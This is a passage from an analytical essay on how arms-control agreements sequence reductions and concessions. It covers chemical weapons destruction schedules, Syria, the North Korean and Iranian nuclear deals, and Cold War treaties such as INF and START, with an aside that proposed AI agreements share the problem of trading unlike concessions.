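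The order of destruction is in Part IV(A) of the Verification Annex, published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the inspections. The order's four stated aims are to leave every party's security undiminished during destruction, build confidence early, let states gain experience gradually, and work for any mix of weapons and any method of destruction. The first and third aims are in tension because a state that gains experience slowly keeps most of its weapons until late in the process.

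The annex then bases the order on "the principle of levelling out", which it does not define. The U.S. government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* takes this to mean that states with larger stocks destroy more each year, so that all states finish together in the tenth year. In 1988 the term had required stocks to be equal well before the end of the destruction period, but now they would be equal only at zero.

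States sort their weapons into three categories:

| Category | What it covers | Schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weapons based on the most dangerous listed chemicals, including nerve agents and mustard gas | Start by year 2, finish by year 10 |
| 2 | Weapons based on any other chemical | Start by year 1, finish by year 5, in equal annual amounts |
| 3 | Empty munitions, and equipment made specifically for using chemical weapons | Same as Category 2 |

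The second and third categories came first because they were technically easier to destroy. Category 1 had four deadlines, at 1, 20, 45 and 100 percent. For stocks of about 40,000 and 28,000 tons, close to what Russia and the United States declared, they work out like this:

| Deadline | Share destroyed | Russia has left | United States has left | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0% | 40,000 | 28,000 | 12,000 | 1.43 |
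| Year 3 (April 2000) | 1% | 39,600 | 27,720 | 11,880 | 1.43 |
| Year 5 (April 2002) | 20% | 32,000 | 22,400 | 9,600 | 1.43 |
| Year 7 (April 2004) | 45% | 22,000 | 15,400 | 6,600 | 1.43 |
| Year 10 (April 2007) | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | |

The gap in tons narrows at every step, but Russia's stock stays larger by the same proportion until both sides reach zero. More than half the destruction falls in the last three years. Russia would have had to destroy an average of 3,800 tons a year in the second phase, 5,000 in the third and over 7,300 in the fourth.

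The new meaning matters most for a state with a small stockpile. The next table adds a state with 1,000 tons and again assumes that the West German and Italian plan sets a common level of 2,000 tons.

| Tons left | Holder of 40,000 | Holder of 28,000 | Holder of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convention, year 5 | 32,000 | 22,400 | 800 |
| Convention, year 7 | 22,000 | 15,400 | 550 |
| West German and Italian plan, year 5 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
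| West German and Italian plan, year 7 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 600 |

The convention adopted the kind of proportional schedule that France had warned against. Under this schedule, the largest holder's stockpile remains 40 times the size of the smallest holder's until the end of the destruction period. Under the older plan, it would have been only twice the size by year 5.

Percentages were practical because each state measured its progress only against its own declaration, so nobody had to decide how much mustard gas equals a ton of nerve agent. But a state could meet its early deadlines by destroying its least dangerous agents first. Russia's first two plants destroyed mustard gas and lewisite, another blister agent, although nerve agents made up more than 80 percent of its stock.

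The annex let a state ask to move an intermediate deadline without changing the final one, or apply by the ninth year to extend the final deadline to no later than year 15. States with an extension had to report every 90 days. The annex had no transition condition and nothing like the 1990 clause on delays, so one country's lateness did not release another from its deadlines.

### Ten and sixteen years late

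| Category 1 destroyed | Original deadline | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | April 2000 | April 2003 | 1997 |
| 20% | April 2002 | April 2007 | July 2001 |
| 45% | April 2004 | November 2009 | June 2007 |
| 100% | April 2007 | September 2017 | July 2023 |

The deadline for destroying all chemical weapons was the end of April 2007. By then, six countries had destroyed over 22,000 tonnes of chemical agents, almost 32 percent of the declared total, according to the Center for Strategic Decision Research. The parties extended the Russian and American deadlines to April 2012, the latest date the treaty allowed. As that date approached, the United States had destroyed nearly 90 percent of its stockpile and Russia 57 percent, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

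Russia's main difficulty was getting started. The Soviet Union had built a destruction plant at Chapayevsk, in the Volga region, but abandoned it in 1989 after local protests. The Russian government had little money to replace it during the 1990s. Its first working plant, at Gorny, opened in December 2002, more than two years after the 1 percent deadline, and six more followed. Foreign governments paid part of the cost. An exchange of notes published by the UK government (2007) records an agreement by France and Britain to help destroy the stock at Shchuchye, in the southern Urals, although France had wanted chemical weapons of its own twenty years earlier to offset these arsenals.

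The United States began on time but slowed down later, and the last tenth or so of its stock took eleven years to destroy. In the 1980s the army had decided to destroy its weapons at nine storage sites, mostly by burning them, because moving them to a central incinerator seemed too dangerous. Each site therefore needed its own plant and permits, and each had worried neighbours. People living near the depots in Kentucky and Colorado opposed incineration, and in 1996 Congress froze funding for incinerators there while the government studied other methods. The government eventually chose chemical neutralisation, but the main Colorado plant did not open until 2016 and the Kentucky plant until 2019.

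Bernauer reports that in 1988 the Defense Department expected to finish destroying its chemical weapons by 1997 for $2.7 billion. The final cost was around $40 billion. The engineers had underestimated the job, but much of the delay also came from taking seriously the objections of people who lived near the sites. The convention requires states to give the highest priority to protecting people and the environment, which was bound to conflict with its deadlines at some sites.

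### Why the treaty survived the delays

The convention had no rule for a state that had not finished destroying its chemical weapons after 15 years. In December 2011 the parties decided that countries missing the April 2012 deadline should finish as soon as possible, on dates they set themselves and with extra reporting. Iran, which had suffered more from chemical weapons than any other country in recent decades, cast the only vote against the decision.

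The states with small stockpiles finished destroying them before the states with large ones did. Albania finished in 2007, South Korea in 2008 and India in 2009, when Russia and the United States still had more than 30,000 tonnes between them. In 1987, France had feared such an imbalance, but it caused no crisis.

One reason is that the remaining weapons were of little use as a reserve. The annex barred states from moving them out of storage except for destruction, from replacing the chemicals or shells, and from modifying the weapons beyond what destruction required. Inspectors monitored the sites. The stocks were also getting older, and a state that wanted to use them again would have had to do so more or less openly. A state that still held weapons late in the process was also visibly spending billions to destroy them.

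The threat of matching the other side's delay was also no longer effective. In the models of gradual disarmament described earlier, a wronged party punishes its rival by withholding its own next cut. For the United States in 2005, that would have meant keeping leaking shells near American towns because Russia had not yet destroyed its own. Washington instead helped pay for the Russian plants. The 1990 accord would have allowed the United States to slow down, but neither government seems to have regretted lacking that right.

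The balance of chemical stocks mattered a great deal to negotiators in the 1980s, but by the 2000s it hardly mattered to Russia or the United States. Both had large nuclear arsenals, neither planned to use chemical weapons, and the armies that might have fought on the German border had gone home. The drafters had designed the schedule to protect a balance that neither country now cared much about. Its survival is therefore weak evidence that equal-percentage cuts can keep the peace between rivals who still value the weapons they are giving up.

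The examples of Egypt and North Korea, which have not joined the convention, support this reading. Egypt has refused to join while Israel remains outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea is technically still at war with South Korea. Both governments continued to see their weapons, or the option of having them, as part of a balance with a rival, and the convention's ten-year timetable did not lead them to join.

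### Syria's nine-month schedule

Syria disarmed under threat of attack, and no other state disarmed in exchange. On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed at least hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus, and the United States prepared to bomb Syrian government forces. On 14 September, the United States and Russia agreed on a plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons, and Syria joined the convention the same day. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals.

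The OPCW's executive council replaced the convention's usual timetable with a much faster one:

| Step | Deadline | Completed |
|---|---|---|
| Disable production and filling equipment | 1 November 2013 | On time |
| Ship the most dangerous chemicals abroad | 31 December 2013 | June 2014 |
| Ship the other chemicals abroad | 5 February 2014 | June 2014 |
| Destroy all the chemicals | 30 June 2014 | January 2016 |

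The order was sensible because disabling the equipment first kept Syria from replacing what it gave up, and shipping the chemicals out removed them from the war long before they were destroyed. The INF Treaty had likewise required shorter-range missiles to be moved to elimination sites within 90 days. An American ship, the *Cape Ray*, neutralised about 600 tonnes of Syria's chemicals at sea, and plants in several countries destroyed the rest. Even with these delays, all the declared chemicals were gone in little more than two years.

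Syria's declaration, however, was incomplete, and the OPCW's experts kept finding gaps in it. In April 2017 sarin killed dozens of people in Khan Shaykhun, and a joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible. OPCW investigators also blamed the government for attacks with chlorine, an ordinary industrial chemical that no destruction schedule could have eliminated. In April 2021 the parties to the convention suspended Syria's voting rights, the first time they had done so to any member.

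Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and its successors promised to cooperate. The OPCW thought more than 100 sites might need checking, and its inspectors began visiting some of them in 2025. That October the executive council approved a faster procedure for destroying on site any weapons the inspectors found. At the end of 2025, twelve years after Syria's first declaration, nobody had a complete inventory.

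## Trading unlike concessions step by step: North Korea and Iran

Syria gave up its declared chemicals to avoid being bombed. North Korea and Iran bargained for fuel, money and relief from sanctions, and gave up nuclear capability or secrecy in return. Both sides can gain from such a trade, because each may value what it receives more than what it gives. But the trade has no common unit, as there is when negotiators count warheads against warheads, so nobody can say how many tons of fuel oil equal a closed reactor. Some proposed AI agreements have the same problem.

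The concessions also differ in how easily a government can take them back. Suppose each side values what it gives at 10 and what it receives at 15, so both are 5 better off while the deal lasts. Side A can recover 90 percent of what it gave, and side B only 20 percent.

| If the deal ends after both have performed | Side A | Side B |
|---|---|---|
| Value it keeps from what it received | 12 | 1.5 |
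| Permanent loss from what it gave | 1 | 8 |
| Net result | +11 | −6.5 |

The exchange was equal while it lasted, but A does better by ending it than by continuing it. Smaller steps would reduce what B can lose at any one time, but the imbalance would still accumulate as the steps go on.

### Fuel oil for a closed reactor

North Korea and the United States had tried a trade like this before. Under a 1994 agreement, North Korea stopped making plutonium at its Yongbyon complex, and a US-led consortium supplied fuel oil and began building two power reactors. The consortium stopped the oil shipments in 2002 over North Korea's suspected secret uranium programme. North Korea then expelled the inspectors and restarted Yongbyon.

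China, Japan, Russia and South Korea joined the two governments in new talks in 2003. In the joint statement of the Six-Party Talks (2005), North Korea promised to abandon all its nuclear weapons and programmes. The parties agreed to proceed in phases under the principle of "commitment for commitment, action for action". They did not specify in the statement which actions would be exchanged for which, and North Korea tested its first nuclear device a year later.

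The Six-Party Talks set out the exchanges in two agreements. *Initial Actions for the Implementation of the Joint Statement* (2007), dated 13 February, covered the first phase and set the total amount of aid. *Second-Phase Actions for the Implementation of the Joint Statement* (2007), dated 3 October, added dates for the second phase.

| North Korea's action | The other parties' action | Date due | Result |
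|---|---|---|---|
| Shut and seal Yongbyon, readmit inspectors | First 50,000 tons of heavy fuel oil | Within 60 days of 13 February 2007 | Yongbyon shut in July 2007 |
| Disable the reactor, the fuel plant and the reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium | Further aid, up to 1 million tons of oil or its equivalent in all | 31 December 2007 for disablement, none for the aid | 8 of 11 disablement steps and 745,110 tons |
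| Give a "complete and correct" declaration of all nuclear programmes | The United States removes North Korea from its list of terrorism sponsors and lifts a trade restriction | 31 December 2007 for the declaration, none for the American steps | Declaration in June 2008, delisting in October |
| Dismantle the plants and give up the weapons | Left for later talks | None | Never began |

Of the six governments, only North Korea had deadlines in the second phase. By January 2008 it had missed them, but it had received only about 200,000 tons of fuel oil. According to the U.S.-Korea Institute's *SAIS U.S.-Korea Yearbook 2008* (2010), North Korea would "adjust the tempo" of disablement to match the deliveries. The White House was using the same principle to explain why it was waiting for the declaration, according to the Nautilus Institute's *DPRK (North Korea) Chronology for 2008*. This principle,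 "action for action," lets each side withhold its next step until the other moves, so it cannot settle a sequencing dispute when each side thinks the other is behind.

Dividing the aid among five donors also made it harder to control. Each was to provide 200,000 tons, but Japan gave nothing because North Korea had not resolved the cases of Japanese citizens it had abducted decades earlier.

### What inspectors could see, and when

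North Korea delivered its declaration on 26 June 2008. According to *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons Development and Diplomacy*, a report for Congress (Niksch, 2010), the declaration reportedly listed 30.8 kilograms of plutonium, while American intelligence estimated 50 to 60. At roughly six kilograms a bomb, the difference was enough for three to five bombs. The declaration also reportedly left out the number and location of North Korea's weapons.

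President George W. Bush lifted the trade restriction the same day and gave Congress the required 45 days' notice that he would take North Korea off the terrorism list. But the White House added the condition that the parties first agree on a verification protocol and inspectors begin work.

Neither agreement of 2007 contained that condition. In the October text, the United States promised to act "in parallel with the DPRK's actions", and North Korea said that verification belonged to the third phase. Pacific Forum's *Deja vu all over again* (2008) argues that Washington had not changed the terms, because senior American officials had clearly said a protocol must follow the declaration. The better argument for Washington is that nobody could tell whether a declaration was "complete and correct" without checking it. But the negotiators had not specified in the text how or when to check it,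 and the wording supported North Korea's position.

In its July draft protocol, the United States asked for "full access upon request to any site, facility or location". North Korea was willing to open only the places it had declared at Yongbyon. Access anywhere would have given the most assurance, but it might also have shown a hostile power where the bombs were.

Washington did not act when the 45 days ran out on 11 August. North Korea stopped disablement three days later and then began restoring the reprocessing plant. Crail reports in *Verification Dispute Stalls NK Nuclear Talks* that each government accused the other of breaking the agreement.

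Christopher Hill, the chief American negotiator, went to Pyongyang at the start of October and came back with narrower terms. Inspectors could visit declared sites, but could visit undeclared ones only by "mutual consent". The U.S. State Department's *U.S.-North Korea Understandings on Verification* (2008) also lists "scientific procedures, including sampling". On 11 October the United States removed North Korea from its list of state sponsors of terrorism, and disablement resumed.

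In November North Korea said that it had not agreed in writing to any sampling, and the State Department acknowledged that the sampling terms were only a verbal understanding. Samples mattered because laboratory analysis can help show how much plutonium a reactor has produced, independently of its operating records. North Korea also cut the number of fuel rods it was removing from the reactor each day from 30 to 15, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Hedges on Nuclear Sampling*.

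The last round of talks ended on 11 December without agreement. The United States said fuel shipments would stop, but the Arms Control Association's *Six-Party Talks Stall Over Sampling* points out that the United States had just delivered the last of its 200,000 tons. Russia and China kept sending their fuel. By then the United States had made every concession it owed in the second phase and had little left to withhold.

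North Korea launched a long-range rocket on 5 April 2009. After the UN Security Council condemned the launch, North Korea left the talks, expelled the inspectors and, on 25 May, tested a second nuclear device. By its own account, it had reprocessed all 8,000 fuel rods by the end of August.

The two sides had carried out nearly equal shares of their second-phase commitments. *Foreign Assistance to North Korea* (Manyin and Nikitin 2010) reports that North Korea had completed 73 percent of the disablement steps and received 75 percent of the aid. But the other governments could not recover oil that North Korea had burned, whereas officials had designed the disablement to delay a restart by only about a year. The reprocessing plant, which mattered most in the short run, could restart much sooner.

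North Korea was therefore better placed when the process stopped, and it still had all its bombs because the schedule had left them until last. But the other parties had not lost much. The United States spent $146 million on fuel, and Yongbyon made no new plutonium for 21 months. The reactor could make six kilograms a year, so the pause meant one or two fewer bombs. It did not run again until 2013, although by then North Korea was also enriching uranium.

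### What Iran removed before the sanctions ended

Iran had centrifuges to bargain with but no bombs. Centrifuges enrich uranium by raising the share of the isotope uranium-235, which typically needs to be less than 5 percent for power reactors and about 90 percent for weapons. In July 2015 Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. The deal limited Iran's enrichment in exchange for relief from sanctions.

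| | Before the deal | By 16 January 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges at Natanz | Over 16,000 | 5,060 |
| Centrifuges at Fordow, an underground plant | About 2,700 | 1,044, none enriching uranium |
| Enriched uranium | Over 11,000 kg | Under 300 kg |
| Reactor at Arak, which could have made plutonium | Under construction | Core removed and filled with concrete |

The figures for January 2016 come from the Arms Control Association's *The P5+1 and Iran Nuclear Deal Alert, January 21*. The U.S. Department of Energy (2017) reports that Iran shipped 25,000 pounds of uranium abroad. Iran could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent. SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, notes that the 300-kilogram limit was to last 15 years.

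The order of steps was much tighter than in the Korean agreements:

1. In October 2015 the United States and the European Union prepared the legal acts that would lift their sanctions, to take effect later.
2. Iran removed the centrifuges, the uranium and the reactor core.
3. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checked the work and reported that Iran had finished.
4. American, European and UN sanctions relief took effect on the same day, 16 January 2016, known as Implementation Day.

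The *Annex 5 Implementation Plan*, published by the EU's diplomatic service, schedules the lifting of sanctions for the same time as Iran's verified measures. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015) ended the earlier UN sanctions as soon as the Council received the IAEA's report. The deal thus named the IAEA as the judge of whether the condition for moving to the next stage had been met, which the McCloy–Zorin principles had not done, and no government could add a new demand between the report and the sanctions relief.

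Iran still did months of physical work before it received the main benefits, which were also harder to measure than its own concessions. Inspectors could count centrifuges, but no agency could certify that foreign banks would do business with Iran. Many large banks stayed away because other American sanctions remained.

### The snapback and the American withdrawal

Governments that lifted UN sanctions on Iran risked being unable to restore them, since Russia or China could veto a new resolution. The negotiators solved this with a procedure called snapback. Any participant could notify the Security Council of "significant non-performance". The Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted, or the old ones returned. Any permanent member could veto that resolution and so restore the sanctions, but none could use its veto to prevent their return.

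Iran had a weaker safeguard. The agreement recorded that Iran would treat renewed sanctions as grounds to stop meeting its commitments. That let Iran resume enrichment, but it could not quickly replace the uranium it had shipped out.

Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the nuclear deal on 8 May 2018, although the IAEA had found that Iran was keeping within the main limits. He objected that those limits would expire and that the deal did not cover missiles. Within 180 days, Washington restored all its own sanctions, which shut foreign firms out of the American market if they traded with Iran. It did not need the snapback of UN sanctions because its own caused most of the economic harm.

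Iran kept to the limits for another year while European governments tried and largely failed to protect its trade. It then reversed its concessions in steps:

| Date | Iran's step |
|---|---|
| July 2019 | Passes the limits of 300 kg and 3.67 percent |
| November 2019 | Resumes enrichment at Fordow |
| January 2020 | Announces that it will no longer observe limits on centrifuge numbers |
| January 2021 | Enriches to 20 percent |
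| February 2021 | Ends the additional inspections it had accepted under the deal |
| April 2021 | Enriches to 60 percent |

Iranian officials announced the early steps in advance and said they would undo them if the sanctions relief returned. This was action for action in reverse, with each violation meant to increase the pressure against further delay. The violations did not bring the relief back, and they gave Iran experience with advanced centrifuges that no later agreement could remove.

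Iran was clearly in the weaker position in 2018. It had given up about 97 percent of its enriched uranium and a reactor core, while the American concession had consisted largely of permissions that a president could cancel. Iran kept the money it had already recovered, and part of its concession was also reversible because the deal had let it store its dismantled centrifuges at home under seal. North Korea had benefited from a similar imbalance, because its partners supplied fuel in return for a temporary shutdown.

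The American advantage did not last. Iran had no uranium enriched to 60 percent when it signed the deal, but by 13 June 2025 it had an estimated 440.9 kilograms, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further.

### Sanctions without inspectors

Israel began bombing Iran that day, and the United States joined in before the fighting ended 12 days later. Iran has not let inspectors back into the bombed nuclear sites since.

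Britain, France and Germany started the snapback procedure in August 2025. They offered to delay it if Iran resumed talks with Washington, met its inspection duties and dealt with its highly enriched uranium, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. On 19 September a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted failed, with four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions, as the United Nations' *10,001st Meeting* records. Eight days later six earlier resolutions applied again, and their terms include an arms embargo and a ban on enrichment, according to Nichols's (2025) *UN Arms Embargo, Other Sanctions Reimposed on Iran Over Nuclear Programme*.

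IntelliNews' *EU and UK reimpose nuclear sanctions on Iran following snapback mechanism activation* reports that Iran argued the three governments had in effect left the deal by their own conduct and so had no right to use its procedures. The United Nations had declined to restore the sanctions in 2020, when the United States tried to use snapback after leaving the deal, but this time it accepted the European notice. Snapback did what its drafters intended for the governments that had lifted sanctions, but it could not restore the old limits on Iran or show where the uranium had gone.

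In June 2026 the United States and Iran signed a 14-point memorandum on ending a new war that had begun on 28 February, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). They immediately faced another dispute over sequencing. The head of the IAEA said inspectors would visit the enrichment sites, but Tehran said they could come only after a final deal, AP's *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026) reports.

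In November the IAEA asked Iran for "incremental steps" towards access. The agency was "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared but never let it inspect, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran replied that it could not discuss inspections while Trump was threatening to attack its nuclear facilities, Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* reports. On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026).

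## What the agreements share and where they differ

In the Korean and Iranian deals, each step by one government was supposed to prompt the next step by the other. The Cold War treaties mostly scheduled both sides' cuts by date. The comparison should also include the failed agreements, because a feature shared by the successful ones explains little about why they succeeded if the failed ones had it too.

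| Agreement | Unit counted | End state | Interim ceilings | Transition condition | When inspection began | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American and Soviet drafts, 1962 | Weapons by type, and troops | Zero for major weapons | At each stage | A review and a decision | Planned to start with the first cuts | Never signed |
| SALT I, 1972 | Missile launchers | Freeze at unequal levels | None | None | No inspectors | Observed past its expiry in 1977 |
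| SALT II, 1979 | Missile launchers and bombers | Equal ceiling | One | None | No inspectors | Never in force |
| INF, 1987 | Missiles and launchers, weighted by warheads | Zero | One | None | Same month as the first cuts | Cuts finished on time in 1991; treaty ended in 2019 |
| Conventional forces (CFE), 1990 | Tanks, other armour, guns, aircraft, helicopters | Equal ceilings for two blocs | None, but dates for 25 and 60 percent of the cuts | None | Before most of the cuts | Cuts mostly finished by 1995; Russia suspended it in 2007 |
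| US–Soviet chemical accord, 1990 | Tons of agent | 500 tons each, then perhaps zero | Half of each stock, then 5,000 tons | A vote before the last 500 tons | Never began | Never in force |
| START I, 1991 | Missiles, bombers and attributed warheads | Equal ceilings | Two | None | Partly before entry into force | Cuts finished on time in 2001 |
| START II, 1993 | Warheads | Equal ceiling | One | None | Never began | Never in force |
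| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Tons of agent | Zero | 1, 20 and 45 percent destroyed | None | With the first cuts under the treaty | Russia finished in 2017, the United States in 2023 |
| Korean agreements, 2007 | Disablement steps against fuel oil | Zero weapons, with no date | None | Each side waited for the other | With the shutdown, at declared sites | Broke down in 2008–09 |
| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | Centrifuges and kilograms of uranium | Fixed limits | None | A report by the IAEA | Inspectors were already there | Carried out by 2016; the United States left in 2018 |

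### Dates, carriers and inspectors

Four of these agreements (INF, CFE, START I and the chemical convention) led to large, inspected cuts in weapons on both sides. In all four, each stage began on a set date, and nobody had to certify the earlier stage first. The drafts of 1962 and the chemical accord of 1990 would have paused for a decision partway through, when some states would already have given up much of their arsenals.

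Fixed dates were not enough. SALT II and START II had them but failed at ratification, as did the adapted CFE treaty. The successful treaties also needed legislative approval, but legislatures voted before the first required cut, when a refusal would have left neither side exposed. A condition for moving to the next phase can work if it is clear who decides whether it has been met and by what test, as it was in the Iran agreement.

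Negotiators preferred to count large objects such as launchers, missiles and tanks. None of the nuclear treaties required inspectors to follow warheads to destruction. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Overview of the INF Negotiations* (1988) reports that Soviet negotiators asked in 1987 for the INF warheads to be destroyed, but American officials wanted to concentrate on the missiles, partly because destroying warheads would have been hard to verify. Chemical agents can't be seen inside a shell, so the convention relied on inspectors at declared stores.

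No reduction treaty in the table left the two sides at a fixed proportion, although Moscow proposed equal-percentage cuts from the 1920s to the 1980s. Where treaties used percentages, they did so only to set the pace of reductions to an equal ceiling or zero.

The successful treaties avoided the choice about inspection that had divided Khrushchev and McCloy. Bohlen and colleagues date both the first INF inspections and the first Soviet eliminations to July 1988. According to the arms control specialist Nikolai Sokov, the two governments exchanged data and carried out some technical inspections soon after signing START I, more than three years before the treaty entered into force.

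Governments concluded all four treaties between December 1987 and January 1993, after Soviet policy had changed. This timing makes these patterns hard to interpret, because the same designs might have failed ten years earlier.

### Offers that Moscow refused before 1987

Earlier American offers support the view that politics produced the INF agreement. In March 1983 the United States proposed an equal global limit on INF warheads and said it would consider any number between zero and 572. When the Soviet delegation would not name a number, the Americans suggested several between 50 and 450. The Soviet Union rejected them all because each would have allowed some American missiles in Europe. The United States had been offering an equal limit for four years when Gorbachev accepted a limit of zero.

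The timing of the INF schedule also suggests that agreement came first. In the spring of 1987 the two sides disagreed about sequencing. Washington wanted the Soviet Union to cut down to the American level in the first phase, so that the sides would be equal as early as possible. Moscow wanted both sides to halve their missiles over three years and finish the reductions in another two. Applied to the warhead totals of mid-1988, the Soviet plan would have left about 1,060 Soviet warheads and 340 American ones after three years.

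When Gorbachev accepted the elimination of all these missiles on 22 July, the two sides still disagreed about who should cut first. Once both leaders wanted the treaty, their delegations were able to settle this in the last weeks before the signing in December. Both sides would cut from the first day, as Moscow wanted, and they would be equal after 29 of the 36 months, later than Washington had first asked.

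Choosing zero and a short timetable also made the rest of the treaty easier to write. Because the reductions would take only three years, both sides could ban production and flight tests immediately. Over five years, they would have needed to keep testing missiles to be sure the remaining ones worked.

In *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, Savranskaya and Blanton trace the change in Soviet thinking to well before Gorbachev. Official doctrine called for advances of 150 kilometres a day in a European war. Studies by General Staff analysts in 1968 and 1972 found that troops on a nuclear battlefield could not advance even 50 kilometres a day, and that most of them would die of radiation. Communist Party doctrine required a victory, so the finding stayed among the planners until a leader willing to act on it came to power.

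Historians who stress politics disagree about which political factors mattered. Greiner, in *The INF Treaty in Perspective*, credits the trust that Reagan and Gorbachev developed after forty years in which worst-case planning had ruled out trust. *Ronald Reagan and the Cold War* (2018) rates Reagan's empathy and willingness to learn above his military buildup, and calls him Gorbachev's "minor, yet indispensable" partner. Wittner, in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, also rejects the view that the buildup forced Soviet concessions, noting that Gorbachev and his advisers denied it. A weakness of Greiner's explanation is that two governments relying on trust would hardly have needed the most intrusive inspections yet seen in an arms treaty.

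The case that politics made agreement possible is strongest for conventional forces. In *CFE Treaty*, the political scientist Richard Falkenrath argues that the treaty's terms would have been "inconceivable" if the Cold War had not been nearly over. He gives most of the credit to Gorbachev's willingness to overrule his General Staff. Gorbachev had also announced large unilateral cuts before the talks opened.

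### What the terms could still change

Even before Gorbachev, the Soviet government could accept unequal cuts to an equal ceiling if the cuts were shallow and it did not have to admit inspectors. Brezhnev signed SALT II, which would have required much larger cuts from the Soviet Union than from the United States. Political change under Gorbachev may explain the depth of the later cuts and the access for inspectors better than it explains why the Soviet Union accepted unequal cuts.

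The terms also mattered to the US Senate, which had to approve each treaty by a two-thirds vote. Bohlen and her co-authors say that Washington would not have signed the INF Treaty without strong verification, and that the verification provisions won the treaty the political support it needed. In material held at the Reagan Library, the White House promoted the treaty on the grounds that the Soviet Union would give up deployed systems able to carry more than 1,500 warheads, against almost 400 for the United States. The White House called this a precedent for larger Soviet cuts to reach equal levels. An equal-percentage treaty would have been much harder to defend to senators who had voted for Jackson's amendment.

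A balanced schedule should likewise help a leader win over the military, as one did at first in Moscow. The General Staff drafted the three-stage plan to abolish nuclear weapons that Gorbachev announced in January 1986. The first stage would have halved strategic arsenals and removed medium-range missiles from Europe, the second would have brought in Britain, France and China, and the third would have eliminated the remaining weapons. The drafters thought the Americans would almost certainly refuse. If the Americans accepted, the Soviet advantage in conventional forces would matter more. Gorbachev's spokesman later said that adopting the generals' own plan had let Gorbachev "trap" them into supporting deep cuts.

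At a meeting in April 1987, Gorbachev agreed to include the new Oka missile in the INF Treaty, although the Soviet Union had tested it to only 400 kilometres, below the treaty's minimum range of 500. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, was not invited to that part of the meeting. The defense minister, Sergei Sokolov, called the concession a "state crime". Gorbachev replaced him in May, after a West German amateur pilot embarrassed the air defenses by landing in central Moscow. Threats of party discipline silenced other officers, and the Soviet Union had to destroy 239 Okas. Savranskaya and Blanton's account suggests that the generals gave way because Gorbachev had power over them, and that the balance of the schedule had little to do with it.

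START I is better evidence for the value of a treaty because it remained in place after the Soviet Union, one of its two signatories, collapsed. Ukraine, one of the four successor states that took on the treaty, argued over ratification for more than two years, and Washington and Moscow rejected its first attempt. Without START I, Washington and Moscow would have had to negotiate the terms for removing Ukraine's missiles from scratch, and Ukraine was in no hurry.

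The treaty had less influence on how fast Russia and the United States disarmed, because neither needed a deadline to retire old missiles it no longer wanted to pay for. *Nuclear Arms Reductions Roll On*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that Russia and the other successor states had cut the old Soviet force from 2,500 missiles and bombers to 1,760, completing 82 percent of the required reduction years ahead of schedule. A statement in the Federation of American Scientists archive says that by October 1997 both sides had met or were approaching levels not due until December 1999.

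START II shows that good relations were not enough either. Bush and Yeltsin signed it in what Krepon (2021) calls "conditions ripe for breakthroughs", with a weakened Russia as a willing partner, but it never took effect. The Arms Control Association mainly blames the quarrel over American missile defenses, while NTI points to what Russia saw as serious deficiencies in the treaty. On NTI's account, an agreement could fail because one side thought it lopsided, even when relations were good.

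### Cuts without a treaty

If political change was enough, governments should have been able to disarm without a negotiated schedule, and in the autumn of 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union began to do so. On 27 September George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its tactical nuclear weapons, which are shorter-range weapons for use on the battlefield and at sea, and challenged Moscow to do the same. Gorbachev responded eight days later, and Yeltsin confirmed and extended the Soviet promises in January 1992.

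The United States and Russia withdrew perhaps 17,000 weapons from service under the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, according to NTI. Koch (2018), in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*, reports that the total American stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994, faster than in any other period. The number of American nuclear weapons in Europe fell from some 4,000 to about 600 in three years. The reductions under START I, which Bush and Gorbachev had signed in July 1991, took ten years to complete.

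The political scientist John Mueller concludes that formal agreements are unnecessary and often slow disarmament. Nobody negotiated the arms race, he argues, and arsenals can shrink the way they grew, as each side watches the other and adjusts. In his view, Russia was willing to give up some weapons but kept them because they were useful as bargaining chips. The START talks partly fit his account. *Arms Control's Enduring Worth*, a defense of treaties written after the revolutions of 1989, conceded that START would leave each side with about as many strategic weapons as it had when the talks began in 1982.

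The 1991 initiatives had no binding rules, data exchange or verification, which left gaps in what each side knew about the other's weapons. Sokov and Potter, in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992*, describe the choice between parallel statements and treaties as one of "speed versus durability". Gorbachev had offered to negotiate a verifiable treaty on tactical weapons, but Washington was not ready to, and the Soviet Union broke up soon afterwards. Outsiders still have to estimate how many such weapons Russia kept. A study by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR, 2026) finds that unilateral measures in general are quick and flexible but usually lack cooperative monitoring.

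The United States and Russia left a detailed reduction schedule out of the 2002 Moscow Treaty, when they were least worried about each other. According to CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*, it was "relatively easy" to agree on reductions once the Soviet Union was gone. The Congressional Research Service notes that Washington wanted to cut at its own pace.

### Evidence that could separate the two explanations

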